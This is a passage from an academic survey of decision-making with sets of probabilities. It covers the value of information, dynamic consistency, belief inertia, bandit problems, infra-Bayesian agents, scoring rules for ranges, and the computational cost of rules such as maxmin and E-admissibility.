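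Maximality never requires an agent to refuse free evidence. For any belief in the set, the choices permitted after learning include those that are best under that belief. By Good's theorem, learning and then making those choices is at least as good, under that belief, as not learning. Refusing to learn therefore cannot be better than every permitted way of learning and then choosing. The same holds for E-admissibility.

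Bradley and Steele therefore weaken the principle that one should never pay to avoid free evidence. Under their version, a decision rule may permit such a payment but should never *require* it. Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy this weaker principle, and maxmin violates it. They also argue that no plausible rule for sets of beliefs satisfies the stronger principle.

The result depends on leaving the later choice open, and Levi's complete theory doesn't leave it open, because it uses security to choose among E-admissible options. If the agent measures security by lower expectation, it will keep the 0.4 after looking. If it foresees this, looking is worth only 0.05 under every belief, so it must decline to look, as the maxmin agent does.

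Bradley and Steele also criticise some of Seidenfeld's remarks for treating each belief in the set as if it would control the later choice. If it did, looking would gain at least 0.15 under every belief, and declining to look would be forbidden. But the later choice may follow a different belief in the set, so this gain isn't guaranteed.

Even a permission to pay to avoid information is hard to accept when the agent could look and ignore what it saw. Comparing whole plans removes this permission, because looking and then buying, however the coin landed, is better than buying without looking by 0.05 under every belief. Maximality and E-admissibility permit every step of this plan. A maxmin agent also thinks the plan is best at the start, but to carry it out after seeing the coin, it must pay 0.4 for a bet it now values at 0.25.

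### Plans that survive the news

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it is willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Economists often combine dynamic consistency with consequentialism, which here means that once the agent learns an event has happened, outcomes in states outside that event no longer affect its preferences.

Bastianello and colleagues explain that the unanimity rule satisfies both conditions when the agent updates each belief separately. Suppose two options differ only if D happens. Under any belief that gives D a positive probability, the current difference in their expected utility equals the probability of D times the difference after the agent learns D. So if one option has higher expected utility under every belief now, it will still have higher expected utility under every belief after the agent learns D.

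Maxmin agents can reverse their preferences. Suppose an agent can choose between two bets on Ellsberg's three-colour urn, bet III (red or yellow) and bet IV (black or yellow), and somebody will announce whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between red, which then has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black, which has a probability between 0 and 2/3.

| When the agent evaluates the bets | Lower expectation of III | Lower expectation of IV |
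| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the announcement | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | 1/3 | 0 |
| Before the announcement, with a rectangular set | 1/3 | 0 |

The agent plans to take bet IV but wants bet III if it hears that the ball is not yellow. The last row shows a solution associated with the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A set of beliefs is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the possible announcements from one belief with the opinions after each announcement from others always gives a belief already in the set. If the set is not rectangular, the agent can add the missing combinations. Its worst case for a whole plan then combines the worst cases after each announcement, so maxmin agents no longer reverse their plans.

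The drawback is that the agent considers beliefs it has no reason to hold. At the urn, one of its original beliefs is that there are no yellow balls, and another is that there are no black ones. Combining the first belief's probability of "not yellow" with the second's probability of red after that announcement gives red a probability of 1. Other combinations give red a probability as low as 1/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. With these added beliefs, it prefers bet III from the start, so it no longer makes Ellsberg's popular choice.

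The coin mixture also stops being a hedge, because the enlarged set includes beliefs in which E is unlikely if the coin lands heads and likely if it lands tails. The mixture's lower expectation is therefore 0.25. The agent no longer pays to avoid seeing the coin, but only because it prefers to keep the sure 0.4 from the start.

The beliefs the agent must add also depend on what it expects to learn, so two agents with the same evidence about the urn need different sets if they expect different announcements. Bastianello and colleagues show how to enlarge a set without changing the range of probabilities for the announcements or the updated beliefs after each one. They acknowledge that the unanimity rule can then rank fewer options. They think this suits someone who dislikes both uncertainty and later regret. They add that relying on one expert would also avoid the reversal, but that there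 seems to be no objective way to choose the expert.

In 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein published a critical assessment of ambiguity aversion that began an exchange over whether such behaviour can be rational. Bradley and Steele cite it among the works that link violations of independence to avoiding information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make the popular choices in Ellsberg's problems out of a habit of suspecting manipulated odds. If they are right, paying not to look at a coin is a further sign that people are misapplying this habit.

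Bradley and Steele keep sets of beliefs but give up completeness. A defender of maxmin can enlarge the set, have the agent keep to its original plan despite its later preferences, or accept that some information harms an agent that can't bind itself. The criticism seems strongest against the last answer, because a maxmin agent that declines to look at the coin is protecting itself from its own later choice rather than from anything it could learn about E.

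### What is information worth?

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes two ways to measure what information is worth to an agent with a set of beliefs. One is to calculate the information's value under each belief and report the range. The other is to fix a decision rule and calculate how much the information raises the value the rule assigns to the best available plan.

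In the four-option example, an agent that learns whether E will happen can always choose the winning bet, which is worth 1. The value of this information depends on what the agent could get without it:

| Agent | Value without the information | Value of the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single belief, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Single belief, p = 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Maxmin, no coin | 0.40 | 0.60 |
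| Maxmin, with the coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpha-maxmin with α = 0.2, no coin | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If the agent can't use the coin to randomise, the maxmin agent values the information more than it would under any belief in the set. Iskandar's own example has two states and two actions. Each action gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other, and nothing is known about the probabilities. Learning the state is worth between 0 and 1 under any single belief but 2 under maxmin. Allowing the agent to randomise lowers the maxmin value to 1. E-admissibility and maximality don't give a single value, because they may permit several options.

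Iskandar also proves that information never has negative value under maxmin if the agent may choose a plan that ignores it. This doesn't contradict the example of the agent that refuses to look at the coin, because Iskandar's agent evaluates whole plans in advance, whereas the other agent evaluates its options again after looking. If the agent has to respond to the information, the information can have negative value even when the agent plans ahead. In one example, an agent that must act on exactly one of two possible signals can guarantee only −1/2, although it could guarantee 0 by never acting.

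Iskandar applies both measures to a model of two ways to manage the side effects of chemotherapy. Under one reference belief, removing all the uncertainty is worth about £329 per patient. Across the set, the value ranges from about £84 to £514, and under maxmin it is about £189. If research were worthwhile only above £250 per patient, it would be justified under the reference belief but not under some others in the set. Which treatment is better also depends on the belief used.

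## What can be learned from data when beliefs are a set

An agent whose beliefs are a set may not learn from data. Some sets are so wide that no amount of data narrows them. Even with a narrower set, a cautious agent may avoid the choices that would give it useful information.

### Evidence that changes nothing

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time (hypothesis A) or 10% of the time (hypothesis B). The agent has no idea which, so its beliefs give A every probability strictly between 0 and 1. After ten heads in a row, a belief that gave A probability x now gives it

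x × 0.9¹⁰ / (x × 0.9¹⁰ + (1 − x) × 0.1¹⁰).

A probability for A that started at 0.5 is now almost 1. But one that started at about 1 in 3.5 billion has only reached 0.5, and others started lower still. Every value between 0 and 1 can be reached from some starting point in the set, so the agent's range for A is still 0 to 1. The range stays the same after any evidence that is possible under both hypotheses. Philosophers call this belief inertia. An agent that follows the unanimity rule would still not prefer a bet on A to a sure 0.01.

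James Joyce accepts this result. On his view, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change her opinion. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, replies that the problem extends far beyond unusual coins. Joyce wants the set to contain every belief compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence, that is nearly every belief, so the range for almost any claim starts at 0 to 1. The agent could narrow it by learning the claim's objective chance or by deferring to an expert. But an agent with inert beliefs can't learn the chance from observed frequencies, and its range for "this person is an expert" also starts at 0 to 1. Vallinder concludes that the agent's range would stay at 0 to 1 for every claim that its evidence doesn't logically settle.

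### Starting slightly short of ignorance

With two hypotheses, leaving out the most extreme beliefs solves the problem. If the probability of A initially ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, then after three heads in a row it ranges from 0.88 to 0.99999.

This isn't enough when the coin could have any bias, because a belief can start with a moderate probability of heads and still change very little as evidence comes in. Consider a belief equivalent to having seen 100,000 imaginary tosses, 74,000 of them heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, its probability of heads falls only from 0.74 to 0.738. Vallinder proves that if the set contains every such belief whose starting probability of heads lies in some interval, the updated range always covers that whole interval. To avoid this, the agent has to limit the total number of imaginary tosses. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads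 to imaginary tails, but that can't help, because the ratio only determines a belief's starting probability.

Peter Walley's near-vacuous prior does this. Every belief in the set starts with two imaginary tosses, which may be divided between heads and tails in any proportion, including fractions. Before any real toss, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. After k heads in n tosses, it ranges from

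k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2).

| Data | Lowest probability of heads | Highest probability of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tosses | 0 | 1 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 0.599 | 0.601 |

*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes why statisticians find such sets attractive. The sets treat all outcomes alike, and the starting range of probabilities for an event doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides up the alternatives. A uniform distribution lacks the second property, because the probability it gives an event depends on how the agent describes the alternatives.

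An agent with this prior is ignorant about the next toss but not about everything. It assigns a probability of at most 1/3 to the first two tosses differing, while for a fair coin the probability is 1/2. The conclusions also depend on the choice of two imaginary tosses. With twenty, observing six heads in ten tosses would leave the probability of heads on the next toss anywhere from 0.20 to 0.87.

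### When observations may be wrong

Piatti and colleagues find that even a tiny chance of misreading the coin can completely block learning with Walley's prior. They trace the failure to beliefs in the set that put almost all their probability on one extreme.

Suppose the agent sees six heads and four tails. If its observations are perfect, the tails are very strong evidence against a belief that the coin practically always lands heads. If 1% of observations are wrong, all four tails might be errors. A coin that always landed heads would produce this sequence of reports about once in 100 million attempts, but some beliefs in the set initially give such a coin a probability so close to 1 that it stays close to 1 after these reports. Other beliefs in the set give equally high probability to a coin that always lands tails. The probability that the next toss will really land heads therefore still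 ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, even after 60 reported heads in 100 tosses.

Such errors are common. A doctor who wants to know how many patients have a disease usually has only test results, which are sometimes wrong. A statistician with a single ordinary prior can often ignore a small error rate because it hardly changes the result, but one who starts with a near-vacuous set of priors can't ignore it.

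Removing the extreme beliefs is the obvious fix. If each belief had to assign at least 0.1 of a toss to each side, out of its two imaginary tosses, the starting range would be 0.05 to 0.95 and the agent could learn from imperfect reports. But it would no longer start from near-ignorance. Piatti and colleagues recommend research on starting points that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance, even if that means giving up the principles that made near-ignorance attractive.

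Susanna Rinard similarly argued in 2013 that a range of 0 to 1 is the wrong response to having no evidence, because it prevents learning and conflicts with sensible judgements about which of two claims is more likely. She also doubted that any particular narrower range would be exactly right. She conjectured that a formal representation of belief can't be both fully accurate and maximally specific.

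Vallinder thinks the most promising answers are to accept that the starting set is partly a subjective choice, or to add weights that show how well the evidence supports each belief. With weights, the range may stay the same while the agent's confidence shifts towards the middle. This would help an agent using Hill's confidence rule, but not one using a plain maxmin rule, which ignores the weights.

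Another answer is to discard beliefs that predicted the data badly. In the example with two hypotheses, suppose the agent sees three heads and drops every belief that made this result less than a tenth as likely as the best belief did. Its probabilities for A then range from about 0.99 to 1. The same method removes the extreme beliefs about the coin with imperfect reports. Vallinder objects that if the agent uses a fixed cut-off, the result can depend on the order of the evidence, and the set may end up empty. He also thinks discarding beliefs goes beyond the evidence.

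That last objection seems too strict. The beliefs that cause inertia are those under which the data were extremely improbable, and ignoring them is about the smallest step beyond the evidence an agent can take. The cut-off for ignoring them is arbitrary, but so is the choice of any starting set narrow enough to allow learning.

### Never trying the uncertain option

In these examples, the data arrive whatever the agent does. But often the agent sees an option's result only if it chooses that option. Statisticians call a repeated choice of this kind a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call the options arms.

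Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds the agent can take a sure 0.4 or bet on E. The chance of E is the same in every round and lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent learns whether E happened only if it bets.

A maxmin agent whose set includes certainty that the chance of winning is 0.25 will never bet, even if it plans all 1,000 rounds in advance. Always taking the sure amount guarantees a total of 400. Under that belief, each bet lowers the expected total by 0.15 and the agent learns nothing useful from it, so for any plan that includes a bet, the lowest expected total across the set is below 400. The agent could pass up as much as 350 over the 1,000 rounds without ever discovering its mistake.

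This depends on the set containing a belief that is certain of the worst chance. If every belief assigned at least 20% probability to a chance of 0.75, the first bet could still have an expected loss of 0.05, but the possible gain in later rounds would make it worthwhile. Christopher Anderson (2012) found a milder version of the problem in a model of ambiguity-averse agents, who experiment too little but would pay more than other agents to be told an arm's true average.

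An agent that limits its largest regret does experiment, because that regret is 350 if it never bets but only about 15 if it bets in the first 100 rounds and then takes whichever option looks better. In this example, E-admissibility applied to whole plans permits experimenting but doesn't require it.

Pierpaolo Battigalli, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci (2015) studied self-confirming equilibria, in which each player's action is best given beliefs that agree with everything the player observes. The beliefs may be wrong about actions nobody takes, because the players never see what those actions would lead to. They showed that greater aversion to ambiguity enlarges the set of these equilibria. A player knows the odds of a familiar action's outcomes from experience, but untried actions are still ambiguous, so a player who is more averse to ambiguity has more reason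 to stay with the familiar action.

For example, suppose a player can bet on E, bet against E, or take a sure 0.4, and learns nothing about E by taking the sure amount. If the player has a single belief, one of the bets must look worth at least 0.5, so the player will try it and start to learn. Always taking the sure amount is therefore not an equilibrium for this player. It is an equilibrium for a maxmin player who values each bet at 0.25, and for a player with smooth ambiguity aversion who gives equal weight to the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, if θ is above 3.6.

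A player with a single belief can also get stuck. If the only bet available is on E, a player who believes E has a 0.3 chance will never take it. A cautious player can get stuck even where no single belief would justify keeping the same choice. This result holds for games in which players move simultaneously, but Battigalli and other colleagues later showed that it can fail when players move in turn.

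### Learning what can be guaranteed

A cautious agent can still explore if it is cautious about some things and optimistic about others. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies a bandit problem in which each arm has a fixed but unknown set of probability distributions. In each round, the agent picks an arm, and then an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. The adversary stands for whatever the agent can't model and need not be a real opponent.

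In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The city can learn the average total but can't count on any pattern in the split between the two destinations. It wants settings that keep waiting times short even if the split turns out badly.

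A learner can't hope to match someone who knows the adversary's choices in advance. Kosoy compares it with someone who knows only the sets:

Regret after N rounds = N × (the highest lower expectation of any arm) − (the learner's expected total reward),

where the adversary makes the learner's expected total as low as the sets allow. Her algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses about which set belongs to which arm, and works as follows:

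1. Find the hypothesis on the list under which some arm has the highest guaranteed reward.
2. Play that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. Stop when the average is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the list.
4. Remove the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and start again.

The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what will happen if it is. If the chosen arm pays at least what the hypothesis guarantees, the learner is doing well, and otherwise it has gained evidence against that hypothesis. The maxmin agent that never bets on E is pessimistic about both.

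Under Kosoy's assumptions, regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Playing 100 times as many rounds therefore cuts the upper bound on the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. If there is a clear gap between the hypotheses, regret grows only with the logarithm of N. This is the case, for example, if under every hypothesis even the highest expected reward of each inferior arm is below the best arm's guarantee by some fixed amount.

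The assumptions are fairly restrictive. Each set must be described by exact equations for average outcomes, as with the total number of trips, and the hypotheses must form a family with a limited number of dimensions. The learner also has to see the outcomes, because the reward alone is usually not enough. Kosoy notes that hypotheses of the form "this arm pays at least 0.3 on average" often lead to poor bounds.

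*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a practical algorithm for a special case. In a simple version, the learner plays one arm for a block of n rounds and then checks whether the average outcome is compatible with what it has seen before. Only a few blocks can fail this check, but each may add up to about n to the regret. The other blocks together add about T/√n over T rounds. The best block length and the resulting total regret are both about T^(2/3). A better version checks after every round and ends a block as soon as the evidence warrants it, which reduces regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

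These guarantees are for a modest goal. Suppose one arm guarantees a reward of 0.4 and another guarantees 0.3 but happens to yield 0.7 in every round. A learner that always plays the first arm has no regret by Kosoy's measure, though it would have received much more from the second.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel for agents whose hypotheses don't include a full description of the world. It combines the maxmin rule with a different way of updating. When evidence rules out some cases, the agent records the utility it expected in those cases under each belief.

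This record lets the agent carry out its plans. Take the agent that planned to spend its sure 0.4 on the coin mixture. Once an ordinary maxmin agent sees heads, it refuses to buy the bet on E. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts the bet against E that it would have bought on tails:

- Buying is worth ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.5 when the probability of E is 0.25, and the same when it is 0.75.
- Refusing is worth only ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.325 when the probability of E is 0.75.

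It therefore buys, as it planned to before seeing the coin.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind and tested it on four kinds of problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. (In reinforcement learning, or RL, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.) To check that the program worked, they gave the agent a single belief in ordinary two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a standard Bayesian agent.

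In the next problem, the chance of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of reward. It would do so even if the first arm kept giving more rewards, so it learned nothing here. Its regret could reach 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chose the first arm. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme pair of chances. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

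The third test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. In this version, the closed box held 10 or nothing, and the smaller prize was 1. The agent correctly left the smaller prize whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. Since the agent knew the accuracy and all the payoffs, this tested how it chooses between policies rather than how it learns.

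Learning mattered in the fourth problem, where the agent didn't know which of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm with the higher chance of reward also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which arm that was but used the worst case for whether the world was risky. The other two agents were Bayesian. One always took the option with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current probability.

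| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
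| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent had a large advantage only over Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior. When the world was usually safe, its caution led to high regret. A wrong choice in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 wrong choices.

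The prior of 1% was also unusually favourable for the comparison. The reported figures imply that choosing the dangerous arm loses about 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would therefore avoid the dangerous arm if it gave a risky world a probability above about 4%. A prior of 10% would also have been badly wrong, but it probably wouldn't have led to disaster.

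Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept. It handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike the regret of Kosoy's algorithm.

### Can a score reward an honest range?

An observer can use the Brier score to learn a forecaster's belief if it is a single probability, but not if it is a set. A forecaster who reports q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If she has a single probability, her expected penalty is smallest when she reports it. But a maxmin forecaster with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 will report 0.5, because her expected penalty is then 0.25 under every belief. Her report is the same as that of someone who knows that a coin is fair, so the observer can't tell the two apart.

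Asking for the whole range doesn't solve the problem. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score consisting of a single number can always make an honest range strictly better than every other report. For maxmin forecasters, a short argument shows why. Suppose a score did make honesty strictly best for a forecaster whose range is 0.25 to 0.75, and that her honest report scores at least as high if the event happens as if it doesn't.

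1. Her worst belief for that report is 0.25.
2. A second forecaster has a range of 0.25 to 0.9. His worst belief for the same report is also 0.25, so it is worth as much to him as to her.
3. His own honest report is worth no more to him than to her, because his set includes all of hers.
4. She strictly prefers her report to his, so he does too, and he will claim the narrower range.

If her report earns more when the event doesn't happen, the same argument applies to someone with a range of 0.1 to 0.75.

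Seidenfeld and his colleagues get around this with a score in several parts, where later parts count only if the earlier ones tie. Another idea is to ask the forecaster separately what a ticket on the event and a ticket against it are worth, then toss a coin to decide which answer counts. The observer draws a price at random and sells her that ticket at that price if her stated value is higher. This works if she considers each ticket on its own, because she will then answer 0.25 to both questions. If she evaluates the two tickets together before the toss, they hedge each other and she will answer 0.5 to both. Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet (2025) propose telling forecasters the ways the user might combine the beliefs in a set, then choosing one at random to determine the score.

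### How many choices reveal a set of beliefs?

An observer who sees only choices faces a harder task. Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique (2020) asked how much data it takes to test a theory of choice, or to recover someone's preferences assuming the theory is true. They used the VC dimension, a measure from machine learning, which here is the length of the longest list of questions for which the theory can fit every possible combination of answers. It grows in proportion to the number of states for expected utility, but is infinite for the maxmin rule when there are three or more states.

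An example with three states and known utilities shows the difference. Each belief is then a point in a triangle. Suppose we mark 20 points on a circle inside the triangle. For each point, there is an option whose expected utility is below 0.4 under that belief, but above 0.4 under the other 19 and at the circle's centre. We then ask someone to choose between each of these options and a sure 0.4.

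- **Maxmin.** Any pattern of answers is possible. Take the centre of the circle, add the marked points for which the person chose the sure amount, and include all their averages. A maxmin agent with this set gives exactly those answers. There are 2²⁰ patterns, or more than a million, and the same construction works for any number of questions.
- **Expected utility.** Each question divides the triangle along a straight line, with one answer on each side. Twenty lines divide a triangle into at most 211 regions, so at most 211 patterns are possible without ties.

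If someone maximises expected utility, an observer who sees her choices on some fixed number of randomly drawn questions can probably predict most of her further choices, and the same number is enough however the questions are drawn. If she follows the maxmin rule and there are three or more states, no number is enough for every way of drawing the questions.

The maxmin rule can still be refuted. A few well-chosen questions can reveal that someone strictly prefers each of two equally good bets to an even mixture of them, which violates uncertainty aversion. An observer who can choose the questions can also find the sure amount that a person considers exactly as good as a given option. If the person follows the maxmin rule, that amount is the option's lower expectation, and it locates one edge of her set. With three or more states, the set can have any number of edges.

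## How hard the rules are to compute

With two states, finding an option's lower expectation requires only checking the two ends of the range. But a problem may have hundreds of states, and the set of beliefs may be specified only by a list of conditions, such as "rain has a probability of at least 0.2" or "the average loss is at most 5". Standard software can usually apply all the main rules to a single decision of this kind. Multi-step plans and networks of related events are much harder, and there is probably no efficient method for some of them.

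### One decision

Suppose there are m states and n options, and every condition on the beliefs is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of probabilities with a number. The lower expectation of option f is then the solution to a linear program:

minimise Σ p_j × f_j, subject to Σ p_j = 1, every p_j ≥ 0, and the conditions on the beliefs.

Maximising instead gives the upper expectation. To find out whether g beats f under every belief, the agent minimises Σ p_j × (g_j − f_j) and checks whether the minimum is positive.

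Under E-admissibility, the agent has nothing to minimise. It looks for any belief in the set that satisfies

Σ p_j × f_j ≥ Σ p_j × g_j for every other option g.

This is called a feasibility problem. Take the sure 0.4 when the alternatives are the bets on and against E, and write p and q for the probabilities of E and not E. The conditions are:

- p + q = 1
- 0.25 ≤ p ≤ 0.75
- 0.4 ≥ p
- 0.4 ≥ q

Adding the last two gives p + q ≤ 0.8, which contradicts the first, so the problem has no solution and the sure amount is not E-admissible. Including the coin mixture would add the condition 0.4 ≥ 0.5, which is false by itself. Adding the two conditions gives the bets equal weight, as the coin mixture does. In general, when an option fails this test, the weights that produce the contradiction give a mixture that beats it.

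The table gives the number of linear programs for each rule when the agent can't randomise. All the counts except the one for minimax regret follow *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010).

| Rule | Programs for n options | Programs for 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin | n | 100 |
| E-admissibility | n | 100 |
| Interval dominance | 2n − 1 | 199 |
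| Alpha-maxmin | 2n | 200 |
| Maximality | up to n² − n | up to 9,900 |
| Minimax regret | n² − n | 9,900 |

Interval dominance requires solving relatively few optimization problems because each option only has to be compared with the one that has the highest lower expectation. Minimax regret requires solving one for each ordered pair of options, because an option's largest regret is the most that any alternative could gain over it under any belief in the set.

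E-admissibility can be tested by linear programming, although theorists used to think it was especially hard to compute because it doesn't reduce to pairwise comparisons. Two groups independently showed how in 2005: Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, and Utkin and Augustin in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli had the basic idea earlier, but it attracted little notice. Each linear program for E-admissibility is larger than one for maxmin because it includes a condition for every alternative, but with 100 options, E-admissibility still requires far fewer programs than maximality. The intermediate criterion that Jansen and colleagues proposed can also be tested by linear programming.

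### Why not list the corners?

A set defined by linear conditions has finitely many corner points, and every lower expectation occurs at one of them. An agent could therefore list the corners once and calculate each option's expectation at every corner. This works well for the bets on E, where the only corners are p = 0.25 and p = 0.75.

But the list of corners can be very long. Suppose there are 100 states in five groups of 20, and the agent knows the probability of each group but not how it is divided among the group's states. Each corner puts the whole probability of each group on one of its 20 states, which gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, corners. By contrast, the linear program for a lower expectation has only 100 unknowns and five equations. Utkin and Augustin note that when the conditions are bounds on the probabilities of events, m states can produce as many as m! corners, which is over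 3.6 million for ten states.

An agent that can randomise can also use the corners to find the best mixture under the maxmin rule. It chooses the probability of each option to maximise a number G, subject to the mixture being worth at least G at every corner. With the two bets and the sure 0.4, this gives G = 0.5 and an even mixture of the bets. Utkin and Augustin replace the search for the worst belief with an equivalent maximisation, so a single linear program finds the best mixture without listing the corners.

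Alpha-maxmin is harder in this case because the agent has to consider the best belief as well as the worst. In an example with three states and two options, Utkin and Augustin solve four programs, one for each corner of the set. Their method that doesn't list the corners requires 21 programs, plus further checks. Listing the corners is therefore sometimes better when there are few of them.

### Working backwards

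When an agent makes decisions in sequence, a plan must specify an action for every possible history, meaning everything the agent might have seen and done before each decision. If there are 16 possible histories before a decision between two actions, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to plan that decision alone.

An agent with a single belief can find the best plan without listing every plan. It solves the last decisions first, replaces each with the expected utility of the best action, and works back to the start. An agent with a set of beliefs can do something similar, but it has to keep every partial plan that its rule permits, because it can no longer summarise what will happen later with one number.

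*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) illustrates this with a walk in the Lake District. Taking a waterproof gives a utility of 10 if it rains and 15 if it doesn't, and leaving it behind gives 5 and 20. The walker can first buy a newspaper with a forecast, at a cost of c. Under her reference belief, the forecast has a 60% chance of predicting rain, and the chance of rain is 70% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. She gives this belief a weight of 90% and allows the other 10% to be any distribution.

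1. Without the newspaper, she can't rank taking the waterproof against leaving it, so she keeps both possibilities.
2. If she has the newspaper, taking the waterproof is better under every belief after a forecast of rain, and leaving it is better under every belief after a dry forecast. She keeps only the plan of following the forecast.
3. At the start, she therefore compares three plans instead of six.

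If the price c is below 0.58, for example 0.5, buying the newspaper and following the forecast beats both other plans under every belief. If c is between 0.58 and 1.58, maximality permits her to buy the newspaper or not, whereas with the reference belief alone she would buy it at any price below 1.2.

Working backwards is valid if it permits the same plans as comparing all the complete plans at the start. This holds if the rule never permits a complete plan containing a partial plan that it rejects at a later point, and if removing rejected plans never changes which of the others it permits. Huntley and Troffaes proved that the method is valid for maximality and E-admissibility if every belief gives every state a positive probability, but that it is not valid for interval dominance or maxmin.

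For maximality, this follows from the dynamic consistency of the unanimity rule, since improving a continuation also improves any complete plan that contains it. The argument fails for interval dominance. Suppose an agent gets nothing unless E happens, in which case it chooses between a sure 0.5 and a sure 0.4. Once E has happened, interval dominance excludes the 0.4. But at the start, the plan to take the 0.5 is worth between 0.125 and 0.375, and the plan to take the 0.4 is worth between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both plans. The argument also fails for the maxmin rule. In the case of the hidden coin, the agent's best plan includes a purchase that the agent refuses after seeing the coin.

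A stronger requirement is that each part of the tree has the same solution by itself as it has within the whole tree. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) calls this subtree perfectness, and notes that it is sufficient but not necessary for working backwards to be valid. In Elga's bets, for example, maximality allows Sally to refuse bet B after refusing bet A if she considers only that choice, but not if she compares complete plans. Working backwards still gives the right solution, because it keeps both responses to B until it reaches the start, and only then rejects the plan of refusing both bets. *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2009) calls the same property "factuality" and shows that a rule can have it only if the rule comes from a complete and transitive ranking, so maximality and E-admissibility can't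 have it in general.

### What happens in practice

Replacing each later decision with a range of expected utilities would save a lot of work. Kikuti and colleagues show that this shortcut can fail for maximality and E-admissibility, under which working backwards is valid, because ranges leave out how the values of different plans vary together. Ranges are enough for maxmin, alpha-maxmin and interval dominance if the uncertainty about each chance event is separate and the agent chooses again at every step, but working backwards may change the answer under these rules.

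Kikuti and colleagues tested the rules on a problem about a pig breeder. Each month for three months, the breeder tests a pig for a disease and decides whether to give it an injection, which costs 100 Danish kroner. After four months, a healthy pig sells for 1,000 kroner and a sick one for 300. The only imprecise probability is the chance that the pig is sick at the start. In the version below, the breeder remembers all previous tests and treatments, so there are 32 possible histories before the last decision.

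| Rule | Plans left, 10% to 20% chance of illness | Time | Plans left, 0% to 50% chance of illness | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin | 1 | 10 seconds | 1 | 16 seconds |
| Interval dominance | 16 | 90 seconds | – | Did not finish |
| Maximality | 2 | 18 seconds | – | Did not finish |
| E-admissibility | 2 | 24 seconds | 7 | 585 seconds |

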